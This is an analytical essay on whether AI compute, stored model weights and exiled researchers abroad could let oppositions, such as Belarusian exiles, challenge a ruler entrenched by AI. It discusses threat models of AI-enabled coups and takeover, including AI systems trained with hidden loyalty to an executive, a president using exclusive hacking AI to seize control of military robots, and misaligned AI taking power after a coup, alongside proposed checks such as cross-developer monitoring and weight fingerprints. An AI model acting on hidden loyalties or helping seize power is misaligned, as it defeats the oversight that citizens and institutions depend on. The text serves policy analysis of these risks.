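# Compute, model weights and AI researchers held abroad as a reserve against AI-enabled entrenchment

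## What a reserve abroad would consist of

A ruler who controls advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could use it to become entrenched, meaning that ordinary political means, such as elections, courts, strikes and protest, could no longer undo the ruler's hold on the state. Specialised chips in foreign data centres, stored copies of trained models, and researchers who had fled would still be outside the ruler's borders. Together they form a reserve that the ruler's opponents might one day use to contest control. Whether they could depends on how much such a reserve can do and how fast the ruler's own lead grows. Hardly anyone has written about this question directly, and most of the relevant arguments come from debates about national AI strategy, open models or economic growth.

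Belarus gives an idea of what an opposition abroad has to work with without AI. Alexander Lukashenko has ruled the country since 1994. After the presidential election of August 2020, which the opposition and most Western countries regard as rigged, hundreds of thousands of people marched for a fair vote. The authorities crushed the protests and detained, beat or convicted tens of thousands, according to *Sviatlana Cichanouskaja atidarė naują biurą Varšuvoje*, a report by the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt. Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, who had run against Lukashenko, left for Vilnius, and in 2022 the exiles formed a government, the United Transitional Cabinet. On 26 November 2026 she opened an office in Warsaw that she wants to become that government's seat. She said there that her final aim is to return to a free Belarus. The mayor of Warsaw provided the office with support from the Polish foreign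 ministry, according to *Cichanovská otvorila vo Varšave nové priestory bieloruskej opozície*, a report by the Slovak agency TASR. It is in a former café that the Solidarity movement used as its Warsaw campaign office before the 1989 election that began Poland's democratic transition, though Solidarity was campaigning inside its own country.

Suppose that a future government in Minsk policed the country with AI systems that never disobeyed, and that the exiles in Warsaw had a data centre, a good model and a few dozen engineers. It is not obvious how these resources would help them.

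### How AI could entrench a ruler

The crackdown of 2020 needed police to make arrests and judges to pass sentences. In its written guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic argues that people trying to seize or entrench power illegitimately have needed this kind of cooperation, with soldiers following orders, officials carrying out policies and citizens complying. When enough of them refused, the attempt became difficult or impossible. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such projects require, and to refuse to help. That is useful only if the ruler has to rely on a model trained to refuse.

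Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the mechanism in more detail in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which it considers well beyond the AI of 2025. A leader has to earn a soldier's loyalty and can lose it, whereas an AI system's loyalty depends on how its developers train it and is the same in every copy. Forethought thinks there will probably be pressure to make such systems obey the law, established rules and ethical norms as well as their leaders, so it does not expect them to be slavishly loyal by default. It describes how that pressure might fail, for example if a military under pressure from a rival buys combat robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles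 which takes priority when the two conflict.

Once AI systems loyal to a ruler are in place, several older checks on his power weaken together. Strikes lose their force if machines can do the strikers' work. The ruler can do without even the allies who helped him to power. If the government depends on taxes from AI companies, it has less reason to care whether citizens prosper, much as in states that depend on oil. The army doesn't have to consist entirely of machines, because, as Forethought points out, past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the end state as an automated army and police of drones and robots, built for total loyalty, that a dictator could use to suppress uprisings.

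AI can take over some of the work of keeping a government in power without robots. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI already greatly reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, and that governments of any type can use it. Entrenchment could therefore happen gradually, with AI replacing informers first and robots replacing riot police much later.

Past cases show less clearly than the argument suggests how much refusal matters. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008), which covers 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. It counts a defection only when security forces stop carrying out orders on a large scale, so routine desertions are excluded. Among campaigns that met a violent crackdown, those with defections were more than four times as likely to succeed. Yet defections occurred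 in only about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones, so many governments lost while their troops still obeyed. Civil servants may have left their posts in some of those cases, but the measure doesn't include them. It is also unclear whether defections cause governments to lose, because soldiers desert governments that are already losing, and data with one peak year per campaign cannot show which came first.

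The underlying research has since been challenged. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined the book that grew out of the article, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They report that it misstated some results in ways that favoured civil resistance. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence that nonviolent campaigns raise defection "limited and mixed". These disputes are mainly about whether peaceful protest works better than violence. The "many hands" argument still holds because it requires only that rulers depend on people who are able to refuse, but the multiplier of four should carry little weight.

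*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure in the longer run, because the technology moves across borders, no secret police can frighten a machine into compliance, and automation leaves behind a growing number of redundant and resentful citizens. A reserve abroad also relies on the technology moving across borders. If nobody can control the machines, the ruler may well fall, but that alone does not give the exiles their country back. Forethought, for example, considers a coup that succeeds at first, until the misaligned AI systems behind it take power. Resentful citizens threaten a ruler who needs their labour or obedience, and Forethought expects AI to remove that need.

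### Chips, weights and people

The reserve would consist of compute, model weights and researchers. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, with the data centres and electricity they need. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and large models can have a trillion or more. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model.

Weights are the easiest part to move. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers), stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, and a drive of that size fits in a pocket. But running the model requires loading all of those numbers into the chips' working memory. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that takes at least thirteen chips linked by fast connections, so a reserve without enough chips could store the model but not run it.

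Chips in turn need a lot of power, cooling, and outside supplies to replace the chip and network parts that fail. A data centre that cannot buy spares loses capacity every year, and few firms make advanced chips. Even a well-stocked site needs someone to keep its drivers and other software secure, especially when a hostile state is trying to hack it.

Both therefore need engineers who can spread a large model over many chips, trace faults, adapt the model to new tasks and keep intruders out. To produce a better model than the one it has stored, the reserve would also need researchers who know how to train one. These people are of limited use on their own, since an exiled researcher without compute can teach and advise but cannot run the experiments that keep knowledge in the field current.

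What a stock of compute can do depends on whether it is used for training or inference. Training produces the model by adjusting its weights on an enormous body of text and other data, and it needs the most compute at once. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. As a rule of thumb, training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Generating one token takes roughly 2 × N operations, so one training run takes about as much computation as generating 3 × D tokens.

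A small group with a model's weights could use a model it could never have trained. For example, if a hypothetical model took 10,000 chips 100 days to train on 10 trillion tokens, an opposition with 100 of the same chips would need about 27 years to repeat the training. With the finished weights, those 100 chips could generate up to about 3 billion tokens a day, or roughly two billion words. The real figure would be much lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train, and many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer.

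An exiled opposition with the same model weights as the government would still be at a disadvantage if it had far fewer chips. Forethought says, in discussing how AI might be shared within a country, that access to a model can leave a dangerous imbalance if one party holds most of the inference compute. The same applies to exiles. A government with a million chips could run ten thousand times as many copies of the model as an opposition with a hundred, or let each copy work far longer on a problem.

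A reserve can include open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and nobody can recall a copy that an opposition has saved. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Exiles who pay for that access can't hold the model in reserve, because the developer can end their subscription or a government can order the developer to end it.

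The most capable models at any given time make up the frontier. A weaker model's lag is the time since the best models were at its level, so a model that can do what the best models could do a year ago has a lag of one year. A stored model that nobody improves falls another day behind with each day that the frontier advances. Forethought notes that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, so some of the frontier's progress is hidden from outsiders. Staying at the frontier is also expensive. Forethought cites a 2024 estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. No government in exile has a budget that large, so any reserve that trains frontier models will in practice belong to a state or a large company.

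### Who is entrenched

What a reserve would consist of depends largely on which government has become entrenched. Belarus is an example of the first case, a state that makes neither frontier models nor advanced chips. What matters most to a reserve is already abroad. Other countries keep advancing the frontier whatever Minsk does, and the exiles' difficulty is getting access to it. Their prospects depend on the host, the state where the chips or the people are located, and on the companies that sell them AI. The entrenched government also has to import its AI, which gives outsiders some leverage over it unless it has a patron, as Lukashenko does. Antena 3's *Belarusul a declarat guvernul în exil al Svetlanei Tihanovskaia „organizație teroristă”*, a Romanian news report, describes his removal as unlikely because the Kremlin is his main sponsor. A small dictatorship whose patron is strong in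 AI could be much better equipped than its own industry would suggest.

In the second case, the entrenched state is the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI, so the ruler controls all or much of the frontier. The reserve shrinks to the chips other countries have already bought, the open weights they have copied, any closed weights someone placed abroad, and any researchers who got out. From then on, the ruler's side may improve faster than the reserve does.

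In April 2025, Forethought placed the AI frontier in the United States, "possibly China in future". While the United States leads, opponents of an entrenched Chinese government could hope for help from a stronger AI industry abroad, but opponents of an entrenched American one could not. Forethought adds that very rapid AI progress might let whoever seized the leading country effectively control the rest of the world too. No country would then be left to host a reserve, so the case for holding one assumes that other states would stay independent for some time after the entrenchment.

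### What an opposition could want from it

An opposition abroad can have at least three goals, and they ask very different things of a reserve.

The organisation must first survive, which means keeping its members safe, maintaining its contacts at home and remaining able to act later. This is hard even without AI. In December 2025 Lithuania transferred Tsikhanouskaya's protection from the service that guards its leaders to the ordinary police, saying that the threat to her had fallen. *Cichanouska przenosi się do Warszawy* (Kurier Wileński, 2026) reports that, according to the exiles, threats from the Belarusian security services then increased. She moved her work to Warsaw early in 2026. *Şefa opoziţiei belaruse în exil, Svetlana Tihanovskaia, va părăsi Lituania* (HotNews.ro) reports that her husband and children were by then living in the United States for their safety. A model well behind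 the frontier might still help such a group secure its communications or sort through leaked documents, but it would not help if the host country lost interest.

Bargaining means getting concessions from a government that stays in power. In September 2026, twenty-five Belarusian prisoners arrived in Vilnius after the United States agreed to lift sanctions on two Belarusian companies. Tsikhanouskaya credits American and European efforts together, but acknowledges in tv3.lt's *Cichanouskaja apie JAV ir Rusijos susitarimą* that in practice the Americans secure the releases. Unlike the exiles, Washington had something Lukashenko wanted. For AI to change this, the reserve would have to contain something the entrenched government needs or fears, and the opposition, rather than its host, would have to decide when to offer or withhold it.

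Regaining control is the most demanding of the three goals, and the United Transitional Cabinet has adopted it, aiming to bring about a democratic transition and defend the country's sovereignty against Russia. Help from abroad may improve the chances of success. In Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 figures, subject to the caution already given, campaigns with open military or economic aid from a foreign state were more than three times as likely to succeed against a violent crackdown, while international sanctions made no measurable difference. But those campaigns had people on the streets or under arms inside the country, facing soldiers who might change sides. Exiles opposing a government guarded by machines could not hope to win the guards over. They would have to disable or outmatch the machines, or reach whichever people the ruler still needed.

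## The view that a reserve abroad keeps control open to challenge

A reserve abroad would be most useful against a ruler whose strength comes from having AI that nobody else can match. In Forethought's report on coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call this exclusive access and treat it as one of the main ways a small group could take over a country. They want to prevent it by spreading powerful AI among several parties. Their proposals are for democracies that have not yet had a coup, and parts of their argument do not apply well to a reserve for exiles.

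### Exclusive access and the case for sharing

Forethought argues that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had AI that excelled at strategy, hacking and weapons design, because others could keep the group in check. The danger arises when a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else.

Forethought expects such a gap to open for several reasons. As training costs rise, fewer developers will be able to compete. The first developer to automate AI research may pull far ahead. A government may also merge the leading projects into one for security. A developer with a large lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its rivals or sabotaging them. Inside the leading project, AI systems may replace the researchers who now need access to the best models, leaving only a few executives or officials with access.

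In one of Forethought's scenarios, a small group of senior officials, including the president, has sole access to the best hacking AI. The president uses it to break into his own army's robots, disable some and impose martial law with the rest. Other uses of AI look more like ordinary politics, such as finding legal loopholes or planning a campaign that wins by a landslide. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson says leaders who can deny their opponents similarly powerful AI could gain a big advantage in the long manoeuvring to remove checks on their power.

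Forethought's proposed remedy depends on the capability. It would have several government bodies oversee military research rather than share that research widely. Hacking tools would go first to the people who secure critical systems. Forethought would make strategic and general intellectual abilities public where possible. Otherwise, it says the developer should give the same access the head of state gets to a range of trusted outsiders, such as people from several parties, officials of trusted foreign governments, journalists and civil society groups. Forethought also suggests supporting frontier development and the supply of compute in more than one country.

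An exiled opposition could plausibly count as a civil society group and would then get good strategic advice. But to regain control from a government guarded by machines, it would need the hacking and military capabilities that Forethought wants to restrict because terrorists and hostile states could also use them.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. The argument for holding the reserve abroad is that he could dismiss auditors or take over a rival developer at home, but could not do so by decree in another country.

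Sharing does less against a ruler who already has a loyal machine army. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson why other people would not use their own AI to stop a coup. If one side has exclusive access, other people have nothing comparable to use. If the military's AI is loyal to the president, they may have an equally good model but cannot install it on robots that the government controls. Exiles could try to hack the robots, but Forethought's hacking scenario assumes an attacker with much stronger cyber capabilities than everyone else, and a reserve would usually be behind.

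### A fallback that its holder can run

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that any state relying on foreign AI can lose it within days.

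Woodward and Rogoyski are writing about national cyber defence. States increasingly need strong AI to protect their networks, and the United States and China decide who gets the best systems. Almost no other state can train its own frontier models, because training takes billions of dollars, gigawatt-scale power and researchers most countries don't have. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store lawfully obtained weights locally, keep enough chips to run them, and practise switching over. Renting an open-weight model from a cloud company would not be enough, because that service could be shut down too. With a stored fallback, a cut-off like the one in June would "degrade capability rather than remove it".

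They put the cost of such a system at tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, gives an idea of the hardware needed. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and Moonshot recommends linked groups of 64 or more. A state could afford such a system, but it would be a great deal of money for a government in exile that gets its office from the mayor of Warsaw.

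A fallback that is behind the frontier can still be useful. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much of cyber defence, such as sorting through system logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not require the best model. An exiled organisation that a hostile security service is trying to hack has the same needs. A weaker model can also sometimes carry out an attack. In tests by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. But a government that expects attacks would presumably defend its military systems better than the simulated company did.

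Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". They worry that attackers will keep getting better models while defenders rely on old ones. Their argument therefore supports a reserve meant to help an opposition survive much more strongly than one meant to win back a country.

They do offer a reason to think a reserve could be renewed. By their figures, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a more than twentyfold reduction over three years even without better chips. A determined state can therefore always build last year's model, although its adversaries may by then have a newer one.

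Proponents cite satellite navigation as a precedent for states paying for a fallback. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington, while Russia revived its own system and China built one. This suggests that some states would pay for independent AI for their own reasons, and exiles might then benefit from it. However, an AI model that is a few years old may lose to a newer one, while a satellite system of the same age can still be used to locate a ship.

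One objection is that a planned reserve is unnecessary because software spreads despite export controls. American controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s, when the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls on AI may fail the same way, but they expect this to happen slowly, and a state locked out for months or years would suffer in the meantime. They also consider that AI progress may level off, which would make a reserve more valuable because a trailing model would stay good enough for longer, but they think it imprudent to plan on this.

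### Why several holders might be better than one

Independent developers can check each other in ways that a single developer cannot check itself. Davidson told AXRP that two separate companies would provide much of this benefit. Each could train its models by its own methods and then examine the other's for hidden loyalties. One company's system could steer a military robot while the other's could shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both.

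Davidson expects that a dictator in the country leading in AI could force its companies to sell abroad only at extortionate prices, which other countries would pay because they had no other supplier. A second supplier, even one with somewhat worse models, would weaken the dictator's leverage because buyers could refuse the worst terms.

Others argue for independent holders as a check on companies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes public AI infrastructure so that states and citizens don't depend entirely on AI that companies control. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, calls for a research commons with its own compute, models and staff, so that scientists can work at the frontier without joining one of a few private laboratories. He concedes that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but thinks scarcity might lead its researchers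 to methods that richer laboratories overlook. He gives no example of this happening in AI, but an exiled group would have to rely on the same hope to do more than run old models.

The capability gap between the independent holders and the leader probably matters more than the number of holders. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that existing checks on power within a government, among companies or between states stop working once one party can plan and act far better than the rest. They think the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve those checks. Forethought says that systems from different developers can monitor each other if their capabilities are similar, but not if one developer has a large lead. Ten groups with old models might therefore check a slightly stronger government but have no effect on a much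 stronger one.

Even equal AI might not be enough to keep control open to challenge. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements, enforced through mechanisms in the chips, that would stop any state from getting too far ahead in AI. It acknowledges that fully equalising general-purpose AI would still leave room for dangerous shifts in the balance of power. This would be a bigger problem for exiles than for states, because exiles have no army or factories with which to act on their AI's advice.

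### What the case assumes about exiles

Woodward and Rogoyski advise states, Konwinski writes about researchers and companies, and Forethought addresses developers and governments. Applying their arguments to exiles requires four assumptions that these writers either do not need or can make more easily.

For this view to hold, a model that lags behind the ruler's must still be useful for what the opposition wants to do. There is a good case that it would be useful for protecting communications and analysing documents, but a much weaker case that it would be useful for defeating an automated army.

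Someone must obtain the weights before the cut-off and keep an intact copy, though duplicating the file is easy. A lawful reserve would consist mostly of open-weight models unless developers of closed models agreed to license or deposit theirs. By July 2026, American companies were already arguing in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese open weights.

The chips must keep running, and Woodward and Rogoyski want them in data centres under the state's own control. Exiles have no territory, so their chips would be under someone else's control.

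Finally, people who can operate and adapt the models must remain free and willing to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski consider such people essential, but they worry that experts will move to countries with better infrastructure. Exiled researchers might face threats as well as better job offers.

These assumptions can fail together. If the host government gives in to the ruler, for example, the opposition could lose its data centre and its engineers' residence permits in the same week.

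### Deterrence

A reserve might also help without anyone using it. If a would-be ruler knows that capable opponents abroad will outlast his takeover, he has less to gain from attempting one. Forethought does not propose a reserve for this purpose, but it argues that many people who could seize power might be opportunists, who would act only if they came across an easy chance. Obstacles that a determined plotter could overcome might therefore still prevent most attempts.

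Suppose that keeping power after a takeover is worth V to him, that losing it again costs him L, and that staying within the law is worth S. If p is his estimate of the chance that he keeps power, seizing it pays when

p × V − (1 − p) × L > S.

With invented values of 100 for V, 100 for L and 50 for S, he needs p to be above 75 percent. A reserve that lowers his estimate of p from 90 to 80 percent doesn't change his decision, but one that lowers it from 80 to 70 percent stops him. So deterrence works best on people who are already in doubt, which fits Forethought's point about opportunists.

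A coup's success also depends on who people expect to win. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, and Davidson thinks a tenth of the army can be enough to take power if the rest believe them. An opposition abroad with powerful AI and a friendly host country could make the outcome look less certain. This only works while the plotters still need human soldiers, so people would have to know about the reserve before machines replaced those soldiers.

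Stored weights could also deter a company from secretly training a model to be loyal to its chief executive, because they preserve evidence. Davidson told AXRP that someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on an old copy, so the company would want to lock the weights away. It could not do that to a copy abroad. Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and saving it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Keeping fingerprints costs almost nothing, and a copy kept for testing does not have to be competitive with the ruler's current model. But this would not deter a head of state who openly demands loyal AI, because there would be no secret to expose.

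A reserve can deter a ruler only if he knows about it, but he can then try to hack it, bomb it or buy off its host. Chan and colleagues warn that when one state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, its rivals have a reason to take or threaten preemptive action. A ruler who took the reserve seriously would have a similar reason to destroy it early. A ruler may also care little about a challenge that could come in fifteen years if he expects to enjoy power until then.

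Rulers who already hold most of the power are the hardest to deter. Davidson considers China and Russia to be at very large risk of entrenchment because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps, and he says that preventing it sometimes feels "a bit hopeless". He thinks refusing to sell them AI would only delay it, since he expects China to develop its own and sell it to other autocracies. Lukashenko took power in Belarus long ago, so a reserve could deter him only from tightening his hold further.

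## The view that a growing lead would make the reserve useless

A ruler who takes power with a small lead in AI might soon have a large one. If AI makes an economy grow faster as it gets bigger, his lead over everyone else widens each year, and a reserve that could have threatened him at the start may be useless later. The people who developed this argument were thinking of rival countries and companies, and exiles start further behind than either.

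### Decisive strategic advantage

This kind of lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, the name the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state or project has one if its technology and other strengths would let it "achieve complete world domination". Katja Grace summarises his reasoning for a reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In the past technology races that Bostrom considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one, which would normally be too little to take over anything. But if progress accelerates as AI improves, a project that starts slightly late can be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

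Some people who want their own country to win the AI race hold a similar belief. *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if one side has roughly human-level AI and the other has much stronger systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts this, arguing that very advanced AI might be decisive against a rival with today's systems but not against one that is only slightly behind. It also cites Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies, for the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. These arguments are more reassuring for a country with an arms industry than for exiles, who have no drones and whose stored model would soon be more than slightly behind.

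A ruler can make a reserve useless without coming close to dominating the world. France, for example, might still be able to defend itself against him even if a few hundred exiles in Paris owned nothing that could get past his guards.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in a dissent for Grace's reading group that new technologies normally spread because a small group that keeps one to itself still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought unlikely. A head of state starts with far more resources. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so its ruler would need only a little more than a threefold gain to outproduce all other countries together.

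### How a small lead could widen

Tom Davidson works out the economic version of the argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative and tentative. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative size stays the same, so an American economy eight times the size of the British one would remain eight times as large.

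Davidson argues that economic growth would keep accelerating if AI and robots could do all human work. Today, a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With such AI, it could spend the extra output on chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output to spend on still more chips and robots. The acceleration would come from this loop combined with the feedback loops that economies already have. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth very much.

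In his model the growth rate is proportional to output. If Y is output and k is a constant, output increases by k × Y² per unit of time, which gives

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting level. Suppose one country starts at 1.1 and another at 1, with no trade or copying between them. If k is 0.03 per year, the smaller country grows at 3 percent a year to begin with.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
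|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 27 | 10.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would still be 1.1 in year 30, when k × t is 0.9. Here it is 11, and nearly all of the widening comes in the last three years. The lead in calendar time stays constant. The smaller country reaches 110 in year 33, about three years after the larger one, but a three-year lead matters far more when output is growing that quickly.

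In the formula, the larger economy becomes infinite a few months after year 30, which no real economy can do. Davidson expects growth to stop eventually at the limits of technology. But the effect doesn't require near-infinite output. By his calculation, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about fourteen years ahead at today's growth rates. If both later reach a point where output doubles every two years, a fourteen-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

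It is uncertain whether output could double that fast. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that robots building other robots could double the stock in about a year with current physical technology and plenty of AI labour. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate a similar doubling time for the output of a fully automated economy. The Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thinks Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Besides fast growth, Davidson's curve needs robot technology to keep improving, because otherwise the growth rate stays constant and the ratio between two countries with equally good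 robots would not change.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single large economy, so a leader with 25 percent of world output would fall behind a bloc with the other 75 percent. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, and he calculates that a similar gain relative to other countries would take the United States to about 70 percent. Cutting off foreign suppliers would reduce the leader's output somewhat at first, but a ruler might think a short slump worthwhile. Allies who tried to outgrow the world together might fear that half of them would later abandon the other half, whereas a single government can stop parts of its economy from breaking away.

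### Whether others could copy fast enough

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader fairly convincing. During the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technologies. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved American training techniques to build its R1 model. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with inference compute. Foreigners who buy a robot can take it apart. Davidson also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services to factories abroad, because most of the world's workers and machines are there. Most of the new robots would therefore probably be built outside the United States.

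Davidson therefore thinks the leading country could outgrow the others only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop copying. Its government would have to ban many profitable sales by its own companies. He says this would conflict with many American values, but that a small group that had staged a coup might do it. Such a group could want dominance for its own sake, and obedient AI systems running the government and the economy would let it enforce the bans. Copying is therefore least reliable after a coup, which is the kind of situation a reserve would be built for.

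Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, thinks copying would fail even without such an effort. In an online exchange with Davidson, he argued that people leak secrets and take products apart at human speed. If research in the leading country ran a hundred times faster than before, foreign engineers would still need months or years to understand a new machine, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also get harder, because once AI systems did the research, there would be no human scientists left to recruit and no research jobs for a human spy to take.

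Davidson asked why copying should be slower than inventing if both sides have AI, since the copier has the product to learn from. Kokotajlo replied that their AI would not be equally good. He estimated that, at the pace in *AI 2027*, a project six months behind would do research at roughly a hundredth of the leader's speed. Davidson compared this to a leader with a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. He accepted that copying could plausibly be too slow in that case.

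He still thought followers might recover. At some point better software would stop bringing large gains, and a follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots took many more years to multiply, the follower would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the two stages to overlap, so that the leader already has more than half the world's useful industry by the time anyone matches its AI.

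How quickly machines can reproduce is therefore one of their main disagreements. In a calculation from Davidson's essay, a company that starts with a trillion dollars' worth of machinery and doubles it every month has 512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly 400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If the machinery doubles once a year, the company has only about 1.7 trillion by then. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year just after human-level AI. He later decided that a much faster one was more plausible than he had thought, because the company's AI would be well past human level by the time the doubling time mattered.

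The leader would also need things that only foreign firms can supply. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. Davidson argued that working with such companies would be much more efficient than replacing them. The companies could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent rival could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because these firms already keep important knowledge offline and in people's heads, and he thought bypassing ASML would take many months. But he conceded that if the leader could sabotage every other AI project for years, ASML would have no other customer to wait for, and he called this probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

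In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo had earlier written that his own case for a widening lead confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He had argued in 2019 that, during the industrial era, a great power thirty years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it. If AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years should then be enough, and he thought a leading project could maintain one. The review explains the mistake with two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart, like the two countries in the table. If 90 percent of the ideas a leader uses are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance still grows slightly but the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

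This correction matters most for a leader who produces a small share of the world's research. A ruler who controlled all the frontier AI companies and kept their work secret might produce most of that research, and public ideas would then do little to help anyone catch up.

### An opposition that starts behind and has no economy

Even the losing country in the table grows tenfold in thirty years, but exiles have no factories or taxpayers whose output they could turn into more chips. If their reserve stayed at 1 while the ruler went from 1.1 to 110, he would end up with 110 times as much as they had, instead of 11 times. The exiles would also start far behind him. If their reserve were a hundredth of that size, he would end up with 11,000 times as much.

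They also could not do much copying themselves. Only the host country or its companies could buy the ruler's new robot, take it apart and build a factory to make the imitation. Researchers who escaped early would know how the ruler's systems worked when they left, but those who escaped after AI had taken over the research might know very little of use, if Kokotajlo is right about who will hold the secrets.

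Waiting for the ruler's growth to stop is risky. Davidson thinks other countries would eventually catch up with a leader that had reached the limits of technology, unless it had used its lead to claim the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a state that captured most of the rest could stay ahead permanently.

Nuclear weapons might keep some hosts independent in the meantime. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still cannot dictate to Russia. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could give whoever is ahead a decisive advantage even over nuclear deterrents, while *Against racing to AGI* argues that a lead that large would be hard to establish. Even if deterrence held, it would protect the exiles' data centre but would not help them return home.

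The opposition's best chance would be early. In the table, the ratio between the two countries rises only from 1.1 to 1.2 by year 15, and a new ruler may still depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse him. But the early period could be much shorter than fifteen years. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, whose title puts the "intelligence explosion" in 2027, meaning very rapid progress once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. If that forecast is right, a reserve that takes three years to fund and build will be too late.

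All of this concerns a ruler in the United States or China. In Lukashenko's case, faster growth abroad would mostly strengthen the countries where his opponents live. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in building up industry quickly, and whether one of them could lose the race to human-level AI and still come to dominate industry. China could be such a state.

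## The view that the reserve would answer to its hosts and suppliers

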